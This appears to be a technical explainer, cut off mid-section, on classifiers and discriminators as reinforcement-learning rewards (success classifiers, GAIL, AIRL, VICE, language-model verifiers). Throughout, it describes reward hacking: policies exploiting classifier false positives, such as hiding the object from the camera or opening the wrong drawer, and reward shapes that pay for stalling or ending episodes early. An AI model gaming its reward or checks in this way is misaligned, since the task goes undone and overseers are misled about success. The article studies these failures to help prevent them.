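# Classifiers as reward functions in reinforcement learning, and how policies exploit their errors

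## How a classifier becomes a reward and why its errors matter

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. At each step the program receives a state, a description of its situation (for a robot, often a camera image and the arm's position), and chooses an action using a learned rule called the policy. A reward function then assigns a number to that state and action, and the sum of these numbers over an episode is the return. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)], where r(s_t, a_t) is the reward at step t and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less.

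In a board game, the rules supply the reward r. A robot that drapes a cloth over a box has no such rules, so a program that rewards it must first find the cloth in the camera image. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots, notes that a robot working from images typically needs a perception system just to determine whether it has done the task. Engineers have often avoided this by adding sensors, such as thermal cameras to track liquids or accelerometers on doors. But for rope or cloth, every part of the object would need its own sensor, as *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) points out.

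A user can often tell whether an outcome is a success more easily than they can write a program to decide it, which is the starting point of *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019). But a training run on a real robot passes through tens or hundreds of thousands of states, far too many to label by hand. So the user labels a small set and trains a classifier on it to label the rest.

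The training set can be very small. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator steers the robot by hand for about five minutes and typically collects 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples. The resulting classifier generally exceeds 95% accuracy on evaluation data. With rewards from such classifiers, plus human demonstrations and corrections, robots learned to insert memory cards and fit timing belts, and reached 100% success on nearly every task in one to two and a half hours of training.

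A success classifier takes a state, image or video and predicts whether the task is done. A discriminator is a classifier trained alongside the policy to distinguish reference data, such as an expert's behaviour, from the policy's own behaviour. A verifier predicts whether a language model's answer is correct. "Reward model" is the general term for any learned model whose output serves as the reward. The true reward is the outcome the designers want, measured independently of the learned reward.

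### From a probability to a reward

A success classifier gives each state a probability p that the task is done. Practitioners turn p into a reward in three common ways: they use its logarithm, they use p itself, or they pay 1 when p exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.85, the three give these rewards:

| Probability p | Reward log p | Reward p | Reward with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
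| 0.0001 | −9.21 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |

The logarithm comes from a theory of control as probabilistic inference, which Fu, Singh and colleagues applied to learned success in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018). They treat success as an event with some probability p in each state. Adding log p over the steps of an episode gives the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so a policy that maximises the sum makes the event likely to hold at every step. That suits balancing better than throwing, which needs to succeed only once. For tasks of the second kind, they derive a different formula. In a simulated block-throwing task with hand-set probabilities, it brought the block to within 0.25 of the target at its closest, against 0.36 for the plain sum, although the average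 distances were about equal.

Far from the goal, log p gives the strongest signal of the three. A move from p = 0.0001 to p = 0.01 raises the reward by 4.6, while p itself rises by less than 0.01. Singh and colleagues observe that log-probabilities often increase smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, which rewards the policy for getting closer. But classifier training does little to control the differences between small values of p that produce this signal. The usual training loss for a negative example is −log(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small. Whether the classifier gives a negative example far from the goal 0.01 or 0.0001 therefore changes its loss by only about 0.01, but changes the policy's reward by 4.6.

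Using p directly removes those large penalties, but also most of the signal. *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy Learning* (2021) describes an image classifier, trained on 6,400 labelled pictures of a hand with and without a cube, whose confidence score serves as the reward. Such a score can be nearly flat across states that the classifier confidently labels as failures. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a maze whose start and goal lie in opposite corners. A classifier trained to convergence may draw a sharp boundary anywhere between the positive and negative examples and give almost zero to every state the policy visits. Standard ways of smoothing the classifier, such as stopping its training early, produced rewards that increased toward the wrong places. *MURAL* instead proposes a classifier whose predictions remain uncertain for unfamiliar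 states.

With a threshold, the reward is exactly zero far from the goal. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, a system for teaching robots industrial assembly by guiding the arm, give a reward of 1 when p is above 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Until the policy happens to reach an accepted state, all its attempts receive the same zero reward. Work on language models shows how much learning depends on that first success. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a task that the starting model never solved. None of them received any reward, and none learned anything. On a version that the model initially solved about 20% of the time, all four learned the task. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, quantify the chance of learning in a small puzzle world. Their algorithm compares attempts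 in groups, and a rare correct action had a 50% chance of being learned when it was expected to win in about 35 groups.

Robot systems use human help to learn from sparse rewards. HIL-SERL loads 20 to 30 demonstrations before training and draws half of every training batch from them, so training includes rewarded states from the start. *Dexterous Grasping with Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward that carries over easily to new tasks, even though its signal is sparse.

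The choice of conversion also changes which behaviour earns more reward. Suppose one policy reaches p = 0.99 half the time and p = 0.01 otherwise, while another always reaches p = 0.3. The average of p favours the first, 0.50 to 0.30, and so does the threshold, 0.5 to 0. The average of log p favours the second, −1.20 to −2.31, because the logarithm heavily penalises values of p near zero. A failed output that scores 0.3 can therefore be worth producing under log p, even though it earns nothing under the threshold.

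### Errors and base rates

A false positive is a failure that the classifier accepts as a success, and a false negative is a success that it rejects. Where the reward is p or log p, "accepts" means the classifier gives a high probability. The false-positive rate is the share of failures accepted, and the false-negative rate is the share of successes rejected. The share of a policy's rewards that are false also depends on how often the policy fails, so it can't be calculated from these rates alone.

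A classifier can be right in about 98% of episodes and still give most of its rewards to failures. Suppose a starting policy succeeds in 1% of its episodes, and the classifier accepts 95% of successes and 2% of failures. In 100 episodes, the policy collects an average of 0.95 rewards from its one success and 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 from its 99 failures. About 68% of its 2.93 rewards are therefore false.

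Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because failures are so common that correct rejections make up almost all of the score. A classifier that rejected everything would score 99% here, one point higher than this one, but would give the policy no rewards to learn from. Precision, the share of acceptances that are correct, is the useful measure, and here it is 32%. To reduce the share of false rewards to 5%, the designers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.05%, so that the classifier accepted only one failure in two thousand.

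If the two error rates stayed constant, the share of rewards that are false would shrink as the policy improved, to 16% at a 10% success rate and 2% at 50%. This is another reason demonstrations help, since they raise the policy's success rate above the range where false rewards outnumber true ones.

The example treats each episode as one judgement, but a robot's classifier usually makes many. At ten decisions a second, the rate in both HIL-SERL and PAKT, it makes a hundred in a ten-second attempt. If it had a 2% chance of error on each frame and the errors were independent, 87% of failed episodes would contain at least one false acceptance. The true figure is lower because neighbouring frames look alike and real errors cluster, but the error rate per frame still differs from the error rate per episode. This difference matters most when a single acceptance decides the outcome of an episode.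 In the robot experiments in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the reward is 10 for success and −0.05 for each step without it, and the episode ends as soon as the classifier predicts success.

### Random errors and repeatable errors

A policy can still learn when two thirds of its rewards are false, provided the errors fall at random. In the example any failure then earns 0.02 on average, whatever the robot did, and a success earns 0.95. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, write this as a formula. If ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate, ρ⁻ the false-negative rate and r* the true reward (0 or 1), the expected learned reward is

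ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*.

The first term is the same for every attempt, so it drops out when the algorithm compares attempts with their average. This leaves the true reward multiplied by 1 − 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.93. The training signal is noisy, and learning from it is slow when only 1% of attempts succeed, but on average it still moves the policy toward real success.

Now suppose that the classifier accepts only one kind of failure, in which the gripper stops in front of the camera and hides the object. It accepts every such picture, and this happens in two of the 99 failed episodes. The false-positive rate is still 2% and the accuracy still 98%. But hiding the object now gets a reward of 1 every time, compared with 0.95 for a real success, and the starting policy does it twice as often as it succeeds. Training will favour hiding the object for both reasons. Once the policy does nothing else, the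 false-positive rate over its episodes is 100% and the accuracy is zero, even though the classifier has not changed.

Classifier exploitation occurs when a policy earns reward by reaching states that the classifier wrongly accepts. This requires no intent. Training reinforces whatever behavior preceded a reward, so, as Lin and colleagues explain, a false positive repeatedly leads the agent back to the same wrong state. A repeatable false negative usually does less harm because the policy can still learn, though more slowly, from the successes that the classifier accepts.

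*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines the distinction between random and systematic errors for verifiers of language-model answers. An error is random if, given whether the answer is correct, it does not depend on the question or the answer's content. The rates of random errors therefore stay constant throughout training. A systematic error does depend on the question or content, for instance on whether the answer contains a certain word, so its rate can rise or fall as the model learns to trigger or avoid it. In the paper's experiments, training could collapse completely even when the false-positive rate started very low.

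By this definition, a frozen image classifier makes almost no random errors, because it always gives the same output for the same image. Its errors act like random ones only when the policy can't control their cause, such as glare or camera noise. Studies that simulate a bad classifier by flipping rewards at random therefore test the milder kind of error.

Not all repeatable errors lead to exploitation either. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A policy learns only from what it tries, so it can miss rare true successes, but it also can't learn to exploit errors it never triggers. The dangerous errors are triggered by behavior close to what the policy already does, and reaching for the wrong object is a likely example. *Robometer* (2026) reports that RoboReward, a robot reward model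 that grades executions from 1 to 5, frequently gave the top grade when the robot handled objects other than the target bowl. The policy trained on those grades often dropped the toy corn into the dish rack instead of the pot.

### Data from before the policy

A success classifier is usually trained before the policy. In HIL-SERL, the operator collects labelled examples, trains the classifier, records demonstrations and only then starts reinforcement learning. The examples show what the operator did, including any failures the operator thought to stage. Other researchers take their negative examples from a policy that acts at random. Fu and colleagues did this for their baseline, a frozen classifier, which failed as a reward in the walking and pushing tasks, two of their three simulated tasks.

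More careful data collection helps only so far, because the states a policy visits late in training depend on the reward, which depends on the classifier, which depends on the data. Including those states in the data would require running the training first. The difference between the data a classifier learned from and the states the policy later visits is called distribution shift.

A policy in training moves towards states with a high p, and each of these is either a success or a false positive. The search therefore selects for errors that overstate success. Classifiers in other fields also face distribution shift, such as when a medical model moves to a new hospital, but the new cases there are not selected for the model's errors. Singh and colleagues ask a person to label the states with the highest p, because only a state the classifier accepts can be a false positive.

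The search space is also very large. HIL-SERL shrinks its camera images to 128 by 128 pixels, but each colour image still contains 49,152 numbers. About 1,200 labelled examples constrain the classifier in only a small part of that space, and elsewhere it extrapolates. Singh and colleagues argue that only negatives covering the entire state space could rule out exploitation, and nobody can collect those for camera images. One response is to keep adding states the policy visits to the negatives during training.

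Practitioners do see this effect. Zhao and colleagues, citing HIL-SERL, warn that a classifier with up to 95% precision after offline training can still produce many false positives and false negatives once a robot trains on it. The HIL-SERL figure was for accuracy, not precision, and the classifier in the example above had 98% accuracy but 32% precision. HIL-SERL's operators collect extra examples to correct such mistakes, which works for the mistakes they have noticed.

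Over a long run the shift can end in over-optimisation, where continued training raises the learned reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Designers often add a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy's behaviour moves away from that of the initial policy, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The penalty slows the approach to true successes as well as false ones. Exploitation can also occur without a fall in the true reward. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a robot in training opened the wrong drawer more often while its success rate was rising. Because the learned reward rises in both good and bad runs, the true reward has to be measured separately, and many designers trained a classifier because they had no easy way to do that.

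## Discriminators trained on demonstrations: GAIL and AIRL

A classifier frozen before reinforcement learning begins can't learn from the errors the policy later finds. Adversarial imitation learning instead retrains its discriminator every round on the policy's latest behaviour. It needs no success labels, only demonstrations, which are full recordings of an expert doing the task. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known version, GAIL.

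Behavioural cloning, the simpler way to use demonstrations, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. But small mistakes lead a cloned policy into states that the expert never visited, where it has no demonstrations to copy, and the mistakes compound. GAIL instead runs the policy in the environment during training and rewards it when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's.

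### One round of GAIL

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program records each pair of state and action, (s, a).
2. The discriminator D, a neural network, takes a training step on these pairs and the expert's. Its output D(s, a) estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy slightly to raise its return, with −ln(1 − D(s, a)) as the reward at each step.
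4. The changed policy acts, and the round starts again.

In Ho and Ermon's notation, D is the probability that the learner produced the pair. Many later papers and the formulas here reverse this. The change in step 3 has to be small because the program estimates its direction from a noisy sample of behaviour.

What does D converge to if the policy holds still? Let ρ_E(s, a) be the share of the expert's visits that fall on a pair, with later steps counting less, and let ρ_π(s, a) be the same share for the policy. Ho and Ermon call these occupancy measures. Each pair contributes

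ρ_E ln D + ρ_π ln(1 − D)

to the objective that the discriminator maximises. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives ρ_E / D = ρ_π / (1 − D), and so

D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), or equivalently D* / (1 − D*) = ρ_E / ρ_π.

The best possible discriminator therefore measures a density ratio. An output of 0.3 means that the policy visits the state-action pair 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as often as the expert does. It doesn't mean that the action was bad, because even a correct move gets a low D if the expert makes it rarely and the policy makes it often.

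Substituting D* into the objective gives, apart from a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are identical. Making the learner harder to distinguish from the expert therefore moves its occupancy measure towards the expert's. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a perfect match would mean that the two policies were the same and that D was 0.5 everywhere.

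This arrangement gives some protection against classifier exploitation. If the policy starts repeating a state-action pair that the discriminator wrongly accepts, ρ_π rises at that pair and the next discriminator update lowers its reward. The drawback is that the reward keeps changing during training and ends up flat. A finished GAIL discriminator that outputs 0.5 for everything can't be used to train a second policy. Its accuracy is 50%, which is the intended result in GAIL but would be a failure for an ordinary success classifier.

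Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. The experts were policies trained on each task's true reward, and each trajectory contained about 50 state-action pairs. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance, whatever the number of trajectories. On the humanoid task, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never passed 60%. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

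*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that GAIL can learn from as few as 200 expert transitions but needs up to 25 million steps of the policy's own experience. The version of the method introduced in that paper reuses old experience and reduces the number of steps by a factor of about ten on average.

### Reading a reusable reward out of the discriminator

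Sometimes the designers want the expert's goal as well as its behaviour, for instance to train a robot with a different body. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extract a reward by restricting the form that the discriminator can take. In their method, AIRL, it must be

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s)),

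where s′ is the next state and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. The program already knows π, so the network learns only f. The odds D/(1 − D) equal exp f / π, which gives the policy's reward:

ln D − ln(1 − D) = f(s, a, s′) − ln π(a|s).

The last term gives the policy a bonus for keeping its choices varied, and f is the learned reward. When the policy matches the expert and D is 0.5, exp f must equal the expert's action probabilities. So f remains informative after the discriminator's output becomes constant.

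In the theory AIRL uses, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities is the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the expert's average choice in that state. The advantage depends on where each action leads, so a reward learned from states and actions doesn't carry over to an environment where the same actions lead elsewhere. If someone moves a wall, for example, the learned reward still favors the old route.

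Demonstrations alone can't settle the matter, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged: the agent collects a bonus on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. AIRL gives this ambiguity a place of its own by splitting f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network g takes only the current state as input, and h can represent the bonuses. Fu and colleagues prove that g then equals the true reward plus a constant, under several assumptions. The true reward must depend only on the state, and each action must have a fixed outcome. The expert must be optimal in the theory's sense, choosing better actions exponentially more often, and training must reach its optimum. Finally, a chain of links must connect every pair of states, where two states are linked if some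 third state can lead to either in one step.

Their experiments support the distinction between the two kinds of reward. In random environments with 16 states, a state-only g recovered the true reward, while a version that also took the action as input did barely better than random behaviour once the transitions changed. In a harder test, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant", then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy. The state-only reward produced a crawl that scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. GAIL's policy, transferred directly, scored −59, and the ant did not move forward.

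Restricting the reward to depend only on state can hurt performance when nothing changes between training and use. On a simulated running cheetah, state-only AIRL scored 892, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840 and GAIL 1,643. Variational Inverse Control with Events later reused AIRL's discriminator form, with success examples in place of demonstrations.

The constant in the proof also matters when the policy can end an episode early. Adding a positive constant to the reward at every step then encourages the policy to prolong the episode, while adding a negative one encourages it to end the episode sooner. If all episodes last equally long, the constant does not affect which policy is best.

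### Rewards that pay for surviving or for stopping

Researchers commonly turn D into a reward in three ways. GAIL's −ln(1 − D) is always positive, ln D is always negative, and the log-odds, ln D − ln(1 − D), can take either sign. All three rise with D, so they rank any two single steps the same way, but they can rank whole episodes in opposite orders.

| D | −ln(1 − D) | ln D | ln D − ln(1 − D) |
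|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | −1.20 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

With the reward −ln(1 − D) and no discounting, a policy can receive more reward for wandering than for finishing the task, even when the discriminator classifies every step correctly. Suppose a policy wanders for 100 steps and the discriminator assigns each one a probability of D = 0.3 of coming from the expert. The total reward is about 35.7. A policy that finishes the task in ten steps, with D = 0.9 throughout, receives only 23.0.

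With ln D as the reward, the same wandering earns a return of −120.4, while ending the episode after one step earns −1.2. Even a perfect imitator, with D = 0.5 for 100 steps, earns −69.3. If falling over ends the episode, the policy therefore gets the highest return by falling over immediately. The log-odds reward gives the wandering a return of −84.7, so it too favours ending the episode early when the discriminator can easily tell the policy from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that this is usually the case at the start of training, when the policy is untrained. The log-odds reward's bias fades as D approaches 0.5, where the reward is zero.

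They also show that GAIL can reward a detour more than the expert's path, even with an optimal discriminator. In their example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while another policy goes back from 2 to 1 once before finishing. The optimal D is 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal and zero for the step back. With γ = 0.99 and natural logarithms, the expert's return is 1.78 and the detour's is 2.44. The step back earns nothing, but it lets the policy earn the reward for the first step twice.

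Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, measured how much of the learning comes from the reward's sign alone. They trained policies in small grid worlds, and in some runs they replaced the discriminator with a constant D = 0.5. In the first task, the agent has to reach a goal square in an empty room. In the second, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In the third, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava. The table gives the share of test episodes that succeeded.

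| Reward | Empty room | Red door | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ln D | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| ln 0.5, a constant | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Learned reward for ending | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

In the empty room, the policy learned the task perfectly from a constant penalty, without any information from the demonstrations, so a good result there is not evidence that the discriminator works. The door task is a better test, because a policy trained with the constant penalty goes to whichever door is nearest. Each figure comes from 60 episodes over three training runs, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.97 is only two or three episodes. The zeros for −ln(1 − D) are much harder to attribute to chance.

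Standard implementations give zero reward after an episode ends, which is why positive rewards favour staying and negative ones favour leaving. The correction in the last row, proposed by Kostrikov and colleagues, adds an artificial "absorbing" state that the agent occupies forever after the end, and lets the discriminator learn that state's reward. If experts usually finish early, finishing early then earns a high reward. But the absorbing state looks the same after every ending, so its reward doesn't separate the red door from the blue one. Jena and colleagues prefer the log-odds reward for this reason. Their comparison used their own reimplementation of the absorbing-state method, which learned slowly, so the results may understate how well the original works.

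### Irrelevant features

The density-ratio argument assumes that the discriminator compares behaviour. With camera images, it can use any difference between recordings of the demonstrations and recordings of the policy, such as the lighting or an object in the background. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) reports that the discriminator did this on simulated robot arms, with 100 human demonstrations per task.

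Their clearest test asks the arm to lift a red block. The environment gives a reward of 1 for each step on which the block is up, to a maximum of 200, and they used this true reward only to evaluate the policy. GAIL, with some improvements, did well, but it failed when they put two more blocks on the table that the task doesn't involve. The discriminator had memorised the initial block positions in all 100 demonstrations, so it could recognise a demonstration regardless of what the arm did. It gave scores near 1 to the demonstrations it had trained on and below 0.5 to 25 new ones by the same kind of expert.

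In a further run, they started the policy's episodes from block positions copied from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the two apart. GAIL's performance recovered considerably, so the extra visual clutter is unlikely to have caused the earlier drop. A change in the gripper's colour between demonstration and training was also enough to degrade performance.

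Unlike the exploitable false positives described earlier, these errors make the discriminator reject the policy's good behaviour because of something the policy can't change, and every attempt gets much the same low score. Żołna and colleagues simulated the extreme case with a perfect "oracle" that gave a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every frame from the policy. With the extra blocks, policies trained on this reward made no progress, so a discriminator can tell expert from learner with 100% accuracy and still provide a useless reward.

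The problem grows as the policy improves. Early in training, the learner moves clumsily, so the discriminator can use movement to distinguish it from the expert. Once the policy moves like the expert, only the irrelevant differences remain, and training pushes the discriminator to rely on them.

Their remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode. These frames contain almost no task behaviour, so a discriminator that can separate the expert's from the policy's must be using irrelevant features. Whenever its accuracy on them is at least 50%, TRAIL reverses their training signal so that the discriminator unlearns those features. TRAIL also ends an episode early when the discriminator's score stays above the episode's median for ten steps in a row, which keeps successful endings rare among the negatives. The comparison method below uses this early stopping but not the constraint on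 early frames.

| Task | Random image distortion in training | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift | No | 115 | 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks | Yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift with extra blocks | No | 5 | 10 |

The figures are approximate best rewards from the first 12 hours of training. The constraint raises the reward from 30 to 180, but without random changes to the images' brightness, cropping and rotation, TRAIL fails too. The method also requires designers to know some part of the data that contains no task behaviour. Early frames work well for a robot arm that starts at rest, but would work less well for a car already in traffic.

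Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, try to do without that knowledge. They reason that a feature which truly marks expert behaviour should do so in every setting, while an accidental one should fail in some. They add a penalty to the discriminator's loss, equal to the squared gradient of the loss with respect to a scaling factor on the discriminator's output. The penalty is small when rescaling the output would not improve the discriminator in any setting. The method needs data from varied settings, such as several experts or stored behaviour from many earlier versions of the policy.

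On a simulated ant, the penalty raised GAIL's score from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304, while a standard regulariser reached 3,292. On the cheetah, the penalty raised the score from 942 to 2,353, still far below the expert's 9,019. Results were mixed in a two-dimensional navigation task. With two discriminator updates per round, plain GAIL scored −22,320 and every strength of the penalty did worse. None of these tasks resembles TRAIL's block-lifting from camera images, so they are weak evidence that invariance would solve the visual problem.

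Ovinnikov and Buhmann also say that a policy that can influence an irrelevant feature may learn to reproduce that feature instead of the behaviour, which is worse than receiving a flat reward. In their hypothetical example, a classifier rewards a camera operator for making pictures that look like those of the right animal, and the operator ends up filming scenery with no animal in it.

### The 2021 comparison of design choices

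There were so many variants that it was unclear which changes had produced the reported gains. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) built one program that could reproduce most of the variants and trained more than 500,000 agents. They varied over 50 design choices at random across ten simulated tasks, then compared choices by the 95th-percentile score of the runs that shared each one, which approximates what modest tuning would achieve. They scored every policy on the environment's own reward.

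Their results confirm the sign bias at scale. In five of the ten tasks, better behaviour goes with longer episodes, because an episode ends when the robot falls. On these tasks, −ln(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards if the program gave zero reward after an episode ended. Adding the absorbing state removed this advantage. Much of GAIL's apparent success on popular walking tasks may therefore have come from a reward that favours staying upright, whatever the discriminator has learned.

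The best reward depended on who gave the demonstrations. The log-odds reward did best with demonstrations from trained policies, but −ln(1 − D) did better with human ones. Orsini and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because the two rewards minimise different divergences. The log-odds reward corresponds to a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which puts no upper limit on the penalty for visiting a state the expert never visits, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence behind −ln(1 − D) is bounded. The human demonstrators paused to think and stopped when they judged the task done, and the policy could not reproduce that timing exactly, so a bounded penalty may work better. The human data covered only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail.

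The findings mostly favour a weak discriminator. A single hidden layer worked best. Without special regularisation, the best learning rate for the discriminator was over 100 times lower than for the policy. Dropout and weight decay, which are commonly used to prevent overfitting, often did as well as methods designed for adversarial training, and the four easiest tasks needed no regularisation. With human demonstrations, smaller discriminators and more regularisation worked better, and it also helped to hide the expert's actions from the discriminator.

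Keeping as much of the policy's past behaviour as possible among the discriminator's negative examples also helped. AIRL's extra parts did not improve ordinary imitation, and the term containing the policy's action probabilities made it worse, mainly when combined with an algorithm that learns from old experience. Fu and colleagues designed those parts for transfer, which the comparison did not test.

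### What discriminators supply in 2025 and 2026

In current work on humanoid robots, the discriminator usually supplies only part of the reward. The standard technique, the adversarial motion prior, trains a discriminator to distinguish short stretches of the robot's motion from reference recordings, and rewards the robot for moving in a style similar to the recordings. A hand-written reward specifies what the robot should do. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) uses a hand-written reward for commanded speed, smoothness, posture, energy use and falls. It adds a weighted style reward from one of two discriminators, depending on whether the robot is moving about or getting up after a fall.

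*Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives an explicit formula for such a reward. With d as the discriminator's score for five consecutive states and α as a weight, the style reward is

α · max(0, 1 − (d − 1)²/4).

This reward peaks at α when d = 1 and is zero when d ≤ −1. Like GAIL's reward, it is never negative, so it gives the robot a small incentive to stay in the episode, which is harmless for walking. The cap limits how much the policy can gain by exploiting the discriminator's errors, and the task reward doesn't depend on the discriminator.

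A style reward depends only on its discriminator's inputs. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, note that motion priors measure the similarity of movements but not the work done by the motors, so a robot can look like a person walking and still waste energy. They added a training stage with tilted gravity, as if the robot were walking downhill. Together with the motion prior, this cut the energy needed for walking by 18.7% in simulation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, gave the discriminator contact forces and momentum instead of the usual movement features. Their robot withstood pushes 16.7% stronger at the same 80% success rate and recovered in about half the time.

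Some groups are now dropping the discriminator. *FMP* (2026) explains that an adversarial prior must be retrained for every new policy, which requires access to the full motion dataset, whereas a generative model can be trained once on the motions, then frozen and used as the reward for many tasks. However, freezing the model removes the protection against exploitation that GAIL gets from updating its discriminator as the policy learns.

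For language models, by contrast, a discriminator can still supply the entire learning signal. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train a model to produce answers that a critic classifies as an expert's. Their first critic judged one answer at a time, which led to the equilibrium problem from GAIL. As the answers approached expert quality, the critic's verdicts became random guesses and training grew unstable. In their final method, RARO, the critic compares an expert answer with the model's answer to the same question and may declare a tie. A small model trained with RARO scored 41.3% on a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell to 36.9% without the comparison, to 38.6% without ties and to 35.4% without a store of old answers to keep the critic from forgetting.

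On Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, RARO reached 54.4%. Training directly on the expert answers reached 40.7%, and reinforcement learning with a program that checks each answer reached 57.7%. On the mathematics problems, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, a larger model reached 57.5% with RARO and 66.2% with reinforcement learning using an answer checker. *AIRL-S* (2025) uses the discriminator more narrowly. It checks final answers to select the model's correct solutions, then trains an AIRL discriminator on them to supply a reward for each reasoning step.

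## Updating the classifier as the policy learns: VICE

Variational inverse control with events (VICE), a method from Fu and colleagues, retrains its classifier throughout reinforcement learning, as GAIL does, but needs no demonstrations. The user provides only success examples, which are states where the task is done, and the negative examples come from the policy.

### Where the reward log p comes from

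Let e_t be 1 if the event the user wants, such as "the block is at the goal", holds at step t, and 0 otherwise. Suppose we learn that the event held at every step of an episode. Which episodes τ = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, …) could have produced that? Write p_t for the probability that the event holds at step t, given the state and action there, and m_t for the probability that action a_t takes the environment from s_t to s_{t+1}. If all actions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

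p(τ | every e_t = 1) ∝ p(s_1) ∏ m_t p_t.

An episode scores highly here if the physics of the environment makes it likely and the event is probable at each step. The policy π produces its own distribution over episodes:

q(τ) = p(s_1) ∏ m_t π(a_t | s_t).

Training brings q as close as possible to the first distribution, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The starting state and the physics appear in both, so they cancel. What remains to maximise is

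E_q[ Σ ( log p_t − log π(a_t | s_t) ) ].

This is ordinary reinforcement learning with log p_t as the reward, plus the same bonus for varied choices as in AIRL.

The derivation fixes the physics in q so that the policy doesn't depend on luck. When a badly thrown block ends up on target, it has usually taken a lucky bounce. A policy computed directly from such episodes would choose actions as if lucky bounces were more likely than they are, and Fu and colleagues warn that direct conditioning produces this kind of risk-seeking behaviour. In their version only the actions can change, so the policy has to succeed under the real probabilities.

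### Every step, one step or any step

The sum above asks for the event at every step, which Fu and colleagues call the ALL query. Their AT query asks for it at one chosen step, so log p counts only there. The ANY query asks for it at least once, and needs a different formula for the value of an action:

Q(s_t, a_t) = log( p_t + (1 − p_t) · E[exp V(s_{t+1})] ).

Here exp Q is the probability that the event happens now or later, and exp V is the corresponding probability for the next state. In words, the event either happens now, or doesn't happen now but happens later.

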